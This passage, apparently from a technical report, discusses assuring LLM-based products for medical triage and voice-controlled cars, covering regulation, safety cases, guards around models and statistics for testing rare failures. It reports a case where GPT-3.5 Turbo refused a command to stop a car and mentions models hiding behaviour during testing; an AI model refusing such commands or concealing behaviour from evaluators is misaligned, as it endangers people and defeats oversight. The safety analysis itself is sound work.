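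A supplier may refuse to describe its methods to every small company that rents its model. The FDA partly solves this by accepting *master files*, in which a supplier gives the agency confidential information that a device maker can refer to without seeing it. A trained model's inner workings are also opaque because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment. The supplier of a language model could therefore open all its records and still be unable to show why the model rated one patient as routine, whereas the supplier of an operating system can show why a function behaves as it does.

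OpenRegulatory (2025), a medical software consultancy, insists that a device built on a language model is just another machine-learning device, and mocks regulatory staff who want to re-evaluate all the rules. The existing rules are indeed useful, since the integrator can answer at least half of the FDA's questions. But a company that trains its own chest X-ray classifier can describe its training data and retrain the classifier when it finds a fault. An integrator that uses a model through an API can do neither, so the same rules leave it with larger gaps.

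### Developers' records and records of use

Outside medicine, makers face similar demands. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, offers three routes for reusing existing software in a safety function. The maker can show that the developers followed the standard, that the software has a good enough record in use, or that the development passes an assessment despite not following the standard. Under ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, a carmaker can *qualify* an existing component by showing that it meets a specification of what it must do in the intended use.

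The first route is unavailable because training a language model bears little resemblance to the development process in IEC 61508. The third needs much the same records as the FDA's Enhanced documentation. The second, a record of use, looks more promising because a popular model may have handled billions of conversations. However, Bloomfield and Rushby stress that predicting from past performance assumes the future will be like the past, and a maker has to justify that assumption when the surroundings or the software change. Most of those conversations were not about chest pain, many were with earlier releases, and nobody recorded whether the answers were right. The integrator can start its own record with one pinned release and a doctor's verdict on each emergency, but strictly speaking it has to start again when the supplier withdraws that release.

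*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for safety cases. In aviation or nuclear power, the safety case changes little between the validation of a design and the next design change. If another company maintains the model, the product's owner cannot count on freezing the design.

Qualification under ISO 26262 fails earlier, at the specification. A carmaker can specify a function that computes square roots and test it against the definition, but "Rate the urgency correctly" is too vague to test this way. Lee and colleagues note that when there is no fixed standard of correctness, people tend to compare an AI system with whatever it replaces and argue that it is no worse. An integrator could compare the triage assistant with a telephone line staffed by nurses. The comparison is sensible, but Lee and colleagues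 point out that the existing service may never have been certified either. Equal performance would therefore not show that either is safe enough.

A numerical target is the same whoever wrote the component. Bloomfield and Rushby call assurance "weak" for failure rates of around one in a thousand and "modest" for around one in a million, and match these with the lower levels of established standards, including the first three of the four levels in IEC 61508. The triage assistant sees 50 emergencies a day, so it would miss about one every 20 days at the first rate and one every 55 years at the second. Before looking for evidence about the model, the integrator should ask the health service how many missed emergencies would be tolerable, because weak assurance may not be enough.

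### Starting from an intended use

European medical device law requires the maker to begin with the *intended use*: what the device is for, who will operate it and on which patients. The maker uses this to work out the hazards, then the safeguards, and then what to monitor after sale. In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt call this order "forward-walking" and argue that it does not suit language models.

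They imagine a tool that helps family doctors decide whether to refer a patient for suspected lung cancer. Its maker intends it for patients between 40 and 85 with common symptoms, and not for emergencies. The doctor uploads an X-ray and types a request. One doctor asks for a report on suspected cancer, but another asks the tool to rule out a lung abscess, and the model answers. The tool is now being used for lung disease in general, although its maker has assessed only the risks of using it for cancer. The wording of the request can cause trouble even within the intended use, because a doctor who already suspects cancer may phrase the question in a way that makes the model more likely to agree.

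Onitiu and colleagues conclude that the maker should "walk backward" to an intended use it can defend, after first studying who is likely to use the model, for which tasks and with what new hazards. Some risks, such as invented findings, come with the model whatever the maker intends, and the maker has to keep monitoring them after sale.

People also use ordinary devices in ways their makers did not plan. The European rules already cover reasonably foreseeable misuse and require makers to revisit their risk assessment, so the reversal may be a matter of degree. But the difference is large, because an X-ray machine has a limited number of controls, while a user can type any request into a text box.

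Onitiu and colleagues write about models with extra medical training. The intended use of a product that relies on prompting can be more or less stable than in their example. Clinicians who use AI Consult never write a request, so its intended use is fairly stable, but the public can write anything to the triage assistant. If a woman asks whether to stop her blood thinners before a dental visit, she has given the assistant a new use, which the integrator has to assess or block. To find such cases, the integrator could let a few hundred people try the assistant before settling its intended use, which is roughly what walking backward would mean in practice.

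The EU's AI Act also covers how an integrator gets information from its supplier. Feakins and colleagues ask what the Act will require of companies that deploy models in high-risk fields without access to their internal workings. Article 25 partly answers this. It places the main duties on the *provider* of a high-risk system, and a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one counts as its provider. The provider and the supplier of a component must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The article also protects trade secrets, so an integrator may still not learn how the supplier trained the model. None of the high-risk duties apply yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

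### Two further standards for road vehicles

Carmakers have two standards that deal with hazards AI often brings. One of them, ISO 21448, covers the safety of the intended function, meaning what can go wrong when every part works as designed. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the usual method as experiment, often on a massive scale. They mention critics who want to add mathematical proof because no set of experiments covers every case. Feakins and colleagues apply ISO 21448 to *latency*, the delay between a command and the response. A model that takes six seconds to answer has not broken down, but a car travels a long way in that time.

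ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. It has only a few short sections on *value alignment*, which it defines as agreement between an AI system's behaviour and both human values and people's intent for the system. Feakins and colleagues list the methods the document suggests and match each with a technique for language models.

| Method in ISO/PAS 8800 | Matching technique | Can an integrator do it with only a prompt and a wrapper? |
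|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Evaluating the model for dangerous abilities, or the product in its setting | Yes, for the product |
| Ethical framework | A structured argument that the system is ethically acceptable | Yes |
| Value specification | System prompts or instructions | Yes |
| Reward modelling | Further training on people's or another model's ratings | Mostly no: it is expensive and usually the supplier's work |
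| Robustness testing | Testing the model on a well-defined task | Yes, if the task is well defined |

Value specification is the entry that matters most for prompted products, because it could give the system prompt a recognised place in a safety argument. The match with system prompts is Feakins and colleagues' interpretation, and it doesn't make a prompt evidence of how the product behaves. For example, a carmaker that writes "always obey a command to stop" has specified a value, but the evidence that the car stops has to come from the two kinds of testing in the table.

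### A safety argument for a car that takes spoken commands

Feakins and colleagues tried these ideas on Talk2Drive, the open-source voice-control system in which GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to stop the car. A program called Whisper turns the driver's speech into text. A language model reads the text together with a prompt written for the situation, such as motorway driving, and chooses a short command script, which operates the car.

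The safety argument is a tree of goals. The top goal is to show that the voice-controlled feature is acceptably safe within a particular vehicle and a defined field of use. The level below covers two possible causes of a single hazard, steering that comes too late. The model's behaviour may not match what the driver needs, or the model may be slow. Each cause has its own goals, and each goal needs evidence.

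For the first cause, the carmaker has to choose a suitable model, evaluate it and add guardrails. The choice should take into account both the supplier's general knowledge of the model and the model's performance in the car. Two goals in this branch remain incomplete. The models made so many errors in choosing scripts that Feakins and colleagues think any carmaker would have to train them further for the task, and nobody has explained how a safety monitor for the model would work. For the second cause, the controls are sufficient computing power, a fast enough model, and continuous testing and monitoring. This branch is also incomplete, because most of the models Feakins and colleagues tried were too slow to steer the car safely.

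The evidence comes from the test with 30 spoken commands, ten each for motorways, intersections and parking. Someone spoke the commands into a laptop's microphone again for each of the four models. The system had no memory of earlier runs. Feakins and colleagues timed the responses and compared the chosen scripts with those from a simple keyword rule.

| Model | Mean delay from speech to script | Longest delay | Agreement with the keyword rule |
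|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (language model only) | 105.1 s | 19 of 30 (63%) |

At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 85 metres during GPT-5.2's mean delay and nearly three kilometres during Gemini's longest. The speech transcriber alone took between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds on average, so the system would have been slow even with an instantaneous language model. Gemini 3 Flash Preview is a reasoning model, and Feakins and colleagues gave up on testing a larger one, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, because it was slower still. They judge such models entirely unsuitable for cars. That is a strong conclusion from one finished run with a preview release, and suppliers have since released newer models. Whichever model it uses, a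 carmaker needs a limit on the longest delay, which cannot be established from the mean.

The agreement figures measure how often a model's choice matches the keyword rule's, not how accurate the model is, and the rule's choices are sometimes strange. For "Please speed up", the rule selects a change to the left lane. All four models selected the same script, which counts as agreement, though a driver might have wanted the car only to go faster. For "Slow down and move to the right lane", GPT-5.2 selected a change of speed, which counts as a disagreement although it carries out half of the request. A disagreement may reflect either a better interpretation or an unsafe choice, as Feakins and colleagues warn, and only a person who looks at each case can tell which.

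The differences between the models are also hard to interpret. Only four commands separate the highest agreement from the lowest, and because each run used new speech, the models did not receive the same text. In the GPT-5.2 run, Whisper turned "I want to leave easily after the event" into Welsh. In the Gemini run, it reduced "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" to "you". The models still chose the expected scripts, to exit and to stop respectively, but nothing in the word "you" indicates that the vehicle should stop, so Gemini's correct choice was probably luck. Feakins and colleagues deliberately used live speech to stress the whole chain rather than the language model alone.

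Their failures need different remedies. The refusal to stop came from the model, which was Talk2Drive's default, and is evidence that the goals on choosing and evaluating a model were not met. The integrator could pick a model that passes, or have ordinary code act on the word "stop" without using a model. The swerve to the left after an empty transcript is even easier to prevent, because one line of code can block any action on empty text. A rule that simple would not have caught the transcript "you", which was neither empty nor obviously wrong.

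Feakins and colleagues claim that such failures are possible even in near-ideal conditions, not that they are representative. Their argument covers only one hazard and two of its causes. It leaves out, among other things, deliberate manipulation of the model, invented answers and the model's tendency to agree with the user. A complete safety case for Talk2Drive would be much larger, and nobody could honestly sign it yet, because parts of even this small one lack adequate evidence.

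### Confidence in the model or in what surrounds it

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer guarding a model to trusting it. They note that this approach is very similar to methods engineers devised years ago for using commercial off-the-shelf software and SOUP in critical products.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between avoiding faults, tolerating them, and managing the failures that still get through. To avoid faults, engineers need to understand a component thoroughly, which they consider infeasible for AI at present. To tolerate faults, the product needs a guard that catches an error before it does harm. To manage failures, the product has to fail safely, as a train does when it breaks down and stops. A safety case in this style relies little, if at all, on the quality of the model. If the guard uses AI, it should have simpler guards of its own, ending with one that engineers can assure by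 conventional means.

In their position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a choice between "safe use of AI" and "safe AI", and complain that attention shifts to "safe AI" as AI makes up more of a system. They want regulators to look at the deployed product rather than the model, and to require or reward external monitoring and fail-safe design in high-risk uses. They also want suppliers to give integrators access to assurance evidence and places to attach external checks.

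For the triage assistant, this advice means looking for a last guard that works without interpreting the patient's message. One candidate is a rule in ordinary code that sends everyone over 60 to the nurse, whatever the model's rating. It would probably have sent her the man with the aching jaw, although the code cannot recognise a heart attack. The rule is easy to verify, but it is crude. If 300 of the 1,000 daily conversations concern people over 60, the nurse has to review all 300, and the rule does nothing for a woman of 45 with the same symptoms. Bloomfield and Rushby's approach works best where a simple and practical guard exists, and such a guard is hardest to find for products that are little more than a general model and a prompt.

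The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, a scheme for AI safety cases by Habli and colleagues, consists of four linked arguments. The first is ethical and concerns who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. The second concerns the whole system in its setting, including backups, monitoring and human oversight, much as Bloomfield and Rushby would want. The third concerns a model trained for a specific purpose. The fourth concerns a general-purpose model and uses evidence such as evaluations, independent audits and red teaming. For each worrying ability, this evidence is meant to show either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that some control reduces the risk.

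A prompted product falls between the last two arguments because the model is general but the prompt gives it a specific purpose. The argument for specific purposes follows six stages of development: defining the model's role in safety, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. An integrator can do the first two and the last two but has no control over the data or the training.

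Two of Habli and colleagues' examples show how much this matters. In the first, engineers set safety requirements for an AI system that detects wildfires from a satellite. The service must find 95 per cent of the active fires the instrument captures, locate them to within 200 metres and inform the emergency services within three hours. The engineers derived these figures from the hazard, so they would apply equally if the detector were a hosted model. The integrator of the triage assistant could write its requirements the same way.

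The second example depends on training. Researchers tested a model that recommended doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can cause serious harm. The model recommended such changes in 35 per cent of cases, while clinicians had made them in 3 per cent. The researchers changed the model's inputs, added a penalty for large changes and retrained it, and its share fell to 8 per cent. An integrator using a hosted model cannot retrain it in this way. It could use the prompt to ask for gradual dose changes and measure the effect, or write code that blocks any change above a limit. The code would stop all sudden changes from reaching patients, which retraining did not, but it would not supply the right dose for patients whose recommendation it had blocked.

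Habli and colleagues have a good reason for including the general model as well. They mention abilities that are worrying in any setting, such as hiding certain behaviour during testing. If a model did that, the integrator's own tests would be worth much less, and only the supplier, or an institute with similar access, could look for it. But they admit that safety arguments for general-purpose models are at an early stage and have not had independent scrutiny. The existing arguments also deal mostly with catastrophic misuse, so the triage integrator would learn almost nothing from them about jaw pain.

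The two views overlap. Bloomfield and Rushby grant that both perspectives have merit when people carry them out well, and the BIG argument includes external safeguards. They differ in how much the safety case may claim for the model. Suppose the word list catches 40 of the 50 daily emergencies and the age rule catches another 5. On the strictest version of Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, the health service has to decide whether it could accept the product if the model missed all the remaining 5 every day. Under the BIG argument, the integrator may claim that the model catches some of those 5, but then needs evidence of how many, from patients whom both the word list and the age rule have missed.

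## How much testing can establish about rare failures

The integrator has to test the model on emergencies and count the failures before claiming that it catches some of those the other safeguards miss. Passing a short test is weaker evidence than people tend to expect. A model that misses 1 emergency in 200 still has about an 8 per cent chance of passing 500 tests in a row. Even a long run of passes may mean little if the test cases differ from the messages patients send.

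### Looking for faults and estimating failure rates

Zhao separates two purposes of testing. In *debug testing*, testers look for failures so that engineers can fix their causes, and they favour hard or suspicious cases. In *acceptance testing*, they treat the product as if it were already in use and check whether the results support a stated level of risk. Zhao compares debug testing to a driving instructor, who makes a learner repeat the difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to an examiner, who follows a set protocol.

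A debug tester of the triage assistant might write a message that mentions chest pain only after three questions about a sick note. An acceptance tester would sample at random from the emergencies that patients actually write in about. If the debug tester finds 40 failures, that is useful, but it doesn't show how many patients will encounter one.

Even a complete list of faults would not give the failure rate. Zhao cites Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

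Most published advice on testing prompted products is closer to debug testing. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from a Singapore government body, covers five risks: invented or inaccurate output, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The usual methods are red teaming and *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions with a scoring method. IMDA leaves the pass mark to each organisation, since a medical diagnosis app needs a different level of accuracy from an app for general enquiries. Passing a benchmark is evidence about the failure rate only if the questions resemble real use, and IMDA recommends public benchmarks only where they represent the app's setting.

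*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Singapore's Government Technology Agency tested two chatbots before their public release. The agency tested each application as a whole, including its system prompt and filters. It wrote 1,600 basic prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers, then applied attack templates to them to make 33,600 harder ones. The safety score is the share of safe responses. The tests revealed risks early enough for the developers to deal with them, but Goh and colleagues call the result a rough empirical assessment and warn that even a perfect score does not imply zero risk.

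### What a run without failures supports

Acceptance testing needs a numerical target. For a safety function that acts on demand, the usual measure is the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the function fails when it is needed. For the triage assistant, this is the chance *p* that it misses an emergency drawn at random from real use.

The assistant passes one test with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose *p* is 1 in 1,000. The assistant then has a 90 per cent chance of passing 100 tests, so 100 passes are no reason to think that *p* is any lower. Its chance of passing 2,995 tests is just under 5 per cent. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would make such a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value that remains is the solution of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which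 is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

When all *n* tests pass, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is close to 3/*n* for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 2,995 passes with no failures support a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, and 29,956 support one below 1 in 10,000.

The 95 per cent confidence means that if an assistant misses at least 1 emergency in 1,000, an integrator who follows this rule has at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting it. The figure describes the procedure, so it is not the probability that a particular assistant is good enough.

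For functions that rarely have to act, IEC 61508 defines each of its four safety integrity levels by a band of failure probabilities. The table gives the number of failure-free tests needed to show that the failure probability is below the upper limit of each band. The last column assumes that the integrator tests on new emergencies as they arrive, at 50 a day.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free tests needed | Time to collect them |
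|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 | Under a day |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 days |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 60 days |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 20 months |

Passing 2,995 tests would not make the assistant a level 3 safety function, because the standard also has requirements for how developers build the software. The bands are also too lenient for the assistant, because they apply to functions that have to act no more than about once a year, like an emergency valve. For functions that act more often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, and the limit for level 1, the lowest level, is 1 in 100,000 hours. At 50 emergencies a day, an assistant that misses 1 in 1,000 fails about once every 480 hours, which is about 200 times the level 1 limit.

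The times in the table also assume that every emergency counts as a test of the model. If the safety case concerns only the five emergencies a day that both the word list and the age rule miss, collecting 2,995 of them takes 20 months instead of 60 days.

### One failure, and what to do next

If the assistant misses one emergency in the 2,995 tests, the results support only a failure probability below about 1 in 630. To support a probability below 1 in 1,000, the integrator needs 4,742 tests if there is one failure and about 6,300 if there are two.

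The integrator should fix the number of tests and permitted failures before it starts. Suppose it plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure and only then decides to continue to 4,742. An assistant that misses exactly 1 emergency in 1,000 then has two opportunities to pass, and the probability that it wrongly passes rises from 5 per cent to nearly 8. Some methods allow testing to be stopped early or extended, but their calculations include the extra opportunities from the start.

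The integrator may prefer to fix the missed case by adding a line to the prompt. That is sensible, but it creates a different product, and strictly speaking the earlier passes belong to the old one. An integrator that corrects the prompt after every failure and keeps adding up the passes will eventually report a clean run, even though no single version of the assistant passed all of those tests.

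A good assistant can also fail the test. One that misses 1 emergency in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing 2,995 tests without a failure. One that misses 1 in 10,000 still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once. If a health service allows no failures, a product therefore has to be much better than the stated limit, or lucky, to pass. A longer test that allows a few failures is less likely to reject a good product, but it costs more.

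Zhao illustrates the decision with an invented customer-support service that is allowed to fail seriously in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations. The estimated failure rate from testing is 1.8 per cent, but the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is 2.9 per cent, so the evidence does not support accepting the service. The true rate may well be acceptable, but the test was too small to establish that.

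### The patients in the test and the patients in use

The formula works only if each kind of case comes up as often in the test as in real use. In one experiment Zhao describes, GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2 per cent on another. If nine tenths of a user's questions are like the easier set and the rest are like the harder one, the expected score is 87 per cent, but it falls to 59 per cent if those proportions are reversed. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the same arithmetic applies to any model that does better on some questions than on others.

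The effect is larger when failures are rare. Suppose the triage assistant misses 1 in 10,000 emergencies that patients describe themselves but 1 in 50 that a relative describes. If relatives wrote 1 per cent of the test messages, the assistant would have an overall miss rate of about 1 in 3,300 in the test and a 41 per cent chance of passing all 2,995 tests. If relatives wrote 10 per cent of the real messages, it would miss about 1 emergency in 480. That is more than twice the 1 in 1,000 rate that the clean run seemed to rule out, even though every test result was correct.

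An integrator may know how many messages come from relatives but not how the relatives word them. Zhao treats this as a separate problem, because a language model may get a case right in one wording and wrong in another that means the same. In the most striking result Zhao cites, Sclar and colleagues changed only the format of prompts, and the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, varied by up to 76 percentage points. Such results show that wording can matter, but they don't measure how often patients use the wordings that cause errors. Old messages from a telephone or web service can help estimate this, though people may write differently to a machine.

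None of this helps against a deliberate attacker. As Zhao points out, an attacker's inputs need not follow the frequencies in the testers' sample, so a security claim needs its own evidence.

### Repeated runs and new patients

The assumption that tests are independent is the easiest to violate by accident. Labelled emergencies cost much more than model runs, so an integrator may run each of 300 recorded emergencies 10 times and count 3,000 tests. If the model's success depends almost entirely on the patient, the nine repeat runs of each emergency add almost no information. The integrator effectively has 300 tests, which support a failure probability below about 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000.

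The same caution applies to the 33,600 harder prompts from Goh and colleagues. There are enough of them to test for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but they are variants of 1,600 basic prompts, about 21 for each, and all are meant to provoke unsafe answers.

Repeated runs are useful for finding out whether the same input sometimes produces a safe answer and sometimes an unsafe one. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) studied this with requests that a model should mostly refuse. He first ran a small open-weight model, Gemma 3N E4B, many times on each prompt at several *temperatures*. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is, and at zero the system picks the most probable token every time. About 5.5 per cent of the answers were failures at temperature zero, 6.8 per cent at 0.7 and 7.6 per cent at 1.0.

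An integrator therefore cannot remove unsafe answers by turning off the randomness, because the most probable answer may itself be unsafe. The figures come from one small model and prompts designed to elicit unsafe answers. A higher temperature does not always raise the failure rate. When Broadwater compared four models, the failure rate of GPT-OSS-20B fell from about 8 per cent at temperature zero to about 3 per cent at 0.8, while the rates of the other three changed little.

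The comparison used 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. Broadwater ran each prompt at temperature zero, first three times, as a typical benchmark might, and then 100 times. After three runs, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma had almost the same average safety scores, 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. After 100 runs, GPT-OSS-20B had a failure rate of 7.8 per cent and Gemma had one of 19.5 per cent.

Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides differences between models. This is partly arithmetic, since the share of prompts with no failures can only shrink as each prompt is run more times. But more runs only make the estimated failure rate more precise, without raising the expected rate. Gemma's answers in the longer test would average about 0.88 under the study's scoring scheme, well below the 0.978 from three runs. The number of runs alone is unlikely to explain this gap, so something else,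 perhaps the scoring, may have differed between the two tests. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* reports the same study, so it is not a second confirmation.

Broadwater treats every run as independent but calls this an approximation because, for example, a temporary fault in the supplier's service may affect several runs. Messages within a conversation are also dependent, because each one affects those that follow. The integrator can account for this by counting each whole conversation as one test and starting it with no memory of the others. But if the real assistant remembers a patient who wrote in earlier that evening, the tests have to include returning patients.

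### Deciding what counts as a failure

The formula also assumes that the oracle is always right. If the doctors who check the answers notice only half the misses, a clean run of 2,995 tests supports a failure probability below 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000. If they instead wrongly mark 1 correct answer in 1,000 as a miss, even a perfect assistant has only a 5 per cent chance of a clean run. To demonstrate a very low failure rate, an integrator needs an oracle with an even lower error rate. The doctors in Korom and colleagues' study of AI Consult agreed only a little more often than chance, so a single doctor's judgement would be far too unreliable.

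The integrator can partly avoid this problem for the urgency rating by testing on cases in which a hospital later confirmed a heart attack or stroke. A line of code can then check whether the assistant rated each case as an emergency. But the confirmed cases leave out patients whom everybody missed and who recovered at home, so the test becomes less representative even as its scoring becomes more accurate.

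Advice in free text offers no such shortcut, and integrators often use another language model to judge it. Broadwater used GPT-4o mini to label 72,620 answers and checked 100 of them by hand. Even if all 100 labels were right, the judge's error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent under the 3/*n* rule. That is accurate enough to compare models that fail 8 and 20 per cent of the time, but not to show that a model fails only once in 1,000 answers. Zhao notes that model judges can favour long answers or answers like their own, and that checking whether several judges agree does not reveal a bias they share.

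A precise definition of failure matters as much as an accurate judge. Broadwater's judge counted an answer to a harmful request as a failure unless it explicitly refused, even if it gave no harmful instructions. He recalculated the failure rates under narrower definitions.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.3 |
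| Also answers without an explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also incoherent answers | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma is worse under every definition of failure in the table, but how much worse depends on the definition. Under the narrowest, an incoherent answer from the triage assistant to a man with chest pain would count as a success, but it is probably a dangerous failure because it doesn't tell him to call an ambulance.

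The last assumption is that the product stays the same during and after the test. Zhao counts the model, system prompt, filters and settings for choosing tokens as part of the tested version. The supplier may retire the model release before a 20-month test on live emergencies ends.

### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers faced these limits with ordinary software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that statistical methods cannot feasibly quantify the reliability of software on which lives depend, because they would require too much testing. A common target in civil aviation is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. Demonstrating that at 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340 years with 1,000 computers running in parallel. Zhao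 also cites Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 work on the same problem, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.

Butler and Finelli also reject two ways of avoiding the testing. One is to extrapolate from how failures become rarer as engineers correct faults. The other is to run several separately written programs together and assume they fail independently, which experiments cannot confirm at such low failure rates. The same objection applies to an integrator using a second model call as a check. If each call misses 1 emergency in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both calls will miss the same emergency 1 time in a million, but confirming that directly would take three million emergencies.

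Many prompted products have less demanding targets. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. Ashmore reasons that standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and that a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where measurement was possible. The triage assistant seems to be such a case, at least for a target of 1 in 1,000. A health service could manage to collect 2,995 confirmed emergencies, though this would be a large job for a small company.

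### Adding earlier knowledge to the tests

An integrator usually has some information before testing begins. It may have tested a similar prompt, or know that the model does well on heart attacks and badly on rare infections. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test results. The assessor first sets out a distribution, called the *prior*, that describes how plausible each failure probability is, and then updates that distribution with the results.

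The choice of prior can greatly change what an assessor concludes from the same test results. An assessor who starts by considering every failure probability equally plausible will conclude from 2,995 passes that there is a 95 per cent chance that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, much as the formula suggests. If a more confident assessor gives earlier evidence the weight of 3,000 further passes, the limit falls to 1 in 2,000. A sceptic who gives it the weight of one failure gets a limit of 1 in 630.

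*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, including Zhao, 2025) proposes a method called HIP-LLM that reports such disagreement. The assessor supplies a range of priors, and the method calculates a range of conclusions. If the whole range of conclusions lies below the health service's limit, the choice among those priors does not affect the decision.

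HIP-LLM also divides the work into domains and subdomains. For the triage assistant, emergencies might be a domain, with heart attacks, strokes and severe infections as subdomains. Results in one subdomain influence the estimates for the others, so the integrator can estimate performance on strokes from fewer stroke cases. The method then weights each subdomain by how often it occurs in use. This sharing is reasonable if the model has similar difficulties with strokes and heart attacks. If the model is especially weak on strokes, many successes on heart attacks will make the estimate for strokes too favourable until the integrator has tested enough stroke cases.

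Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure, which may be more meaningful to a health service than a failure rate. If the assistant misses 1 emergency in 1,000, it has only a 22 per cent chance of missing none in a month with 1,500 emergencies. The method does not remove the difficulties with memory and oracles, because it assumes that each task starts in a fresh session and that somebody has already decided which answers are failures.

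### Testing where failures cluster

Rare failures would be easier to measure if testers knew which inputs were likely to cause them. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took nine templates for school arithmetic problems and made about 100,000 versions of each by varying the names and numbers. They tested three small models, drawing several answers to each problem and comparing the majority answer with the correct one.

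The failures clustered on a few values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a problem about sweetened coffee, 86 per cent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's failures occurred when the recipe called for one part of water. The model tended to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily.

Kim and colleagues use this clustering to reduce the number of tests they need. They begin by choosing all values equally often, note which ones occur in failures, and choose those more often in the next round. After ten rounds they estimate the failure rate, weighting each failure less the more they oversampled its values.

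The same calculation for triage shows why this helps. Suppose 1 emergency in 100 has some feature that makes the assistant miss it 2 per cent of the time, and the assistant never misses the others. In 3,000 random tests, about 30 cases will have the feature, and the tester will probably see one failure or none. If the tester instead includes 1,500 cases with the feature among the 3,000, about 30 failures will appear. The feature is now 50 times as common as in real use, so the tester counts each failure as one fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is then 30/50 failures in 3,000 tests, or 1 in 5,000, the correct rate. An estimate based on 30 failures also varies much less by chance than an estimate based on one.

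The method reduced the number of runs needed by up to a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template with a majority vote over 16 answers. With a vote over 4 answers, the same model on the same template needed almost as many runs as without the method. No other combination of model and template had a reduction of more than about 17 times, and several had less than 2 times. The method still showed differences between models that would rank as equal on ordinary scores. On one template, all three models were more than 99.9 per cent accurate, but Qwen failed 2.4 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B.

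Bloomfield and Rushby expect a language model's faults to be too many and too rare to correct one by one. In these arithmetic problems, though, a single value often accounted for most of the failures, and Kim and colleagues suggest correcting such patterns with further training or added safeguards. The experiment used majority voting, which removes scattered errors and leaves consistent ones, so it was biased towards finding clusters. Kim and colleagues expect their method to work less well when a model answers only once, as it does in most products.

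The method does not transfer directly to open conversation. An arithmetic template has a short list of values for each blank, and the experimenters decided how often each value should occur. Nobody has a list of everything a patient might write, and without real frequencies the tester cannot calculate the weights. Each arithmetic problem also has one correct answer that a computer can check, whereas a triage conversation may need several doctors to judge it. Finally, testers must observe some failures before they can use the method to estimate where failures cluster. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures for an estimate, and a good triage assistant could have too few in most kinds of emergency.

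An integrator could still adapt the idea by writing templates for emergency messages with doctors' help. One template might describe a heart attack and vary the patient's age, the main symptom, who is writing, and whether the message ends with an apology. The doctors would have to confirm that every combination is still an emergency, and a computer could then check the assistant's ratings. Testing might show that the assistant tends to fail when a daughter writes about jaw pain and apologises. The integrator could correct that at once, but to estimate the failure rate for real patients, it would have to find out how common such messages are.

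## Experiments on safety rules given in a prompt

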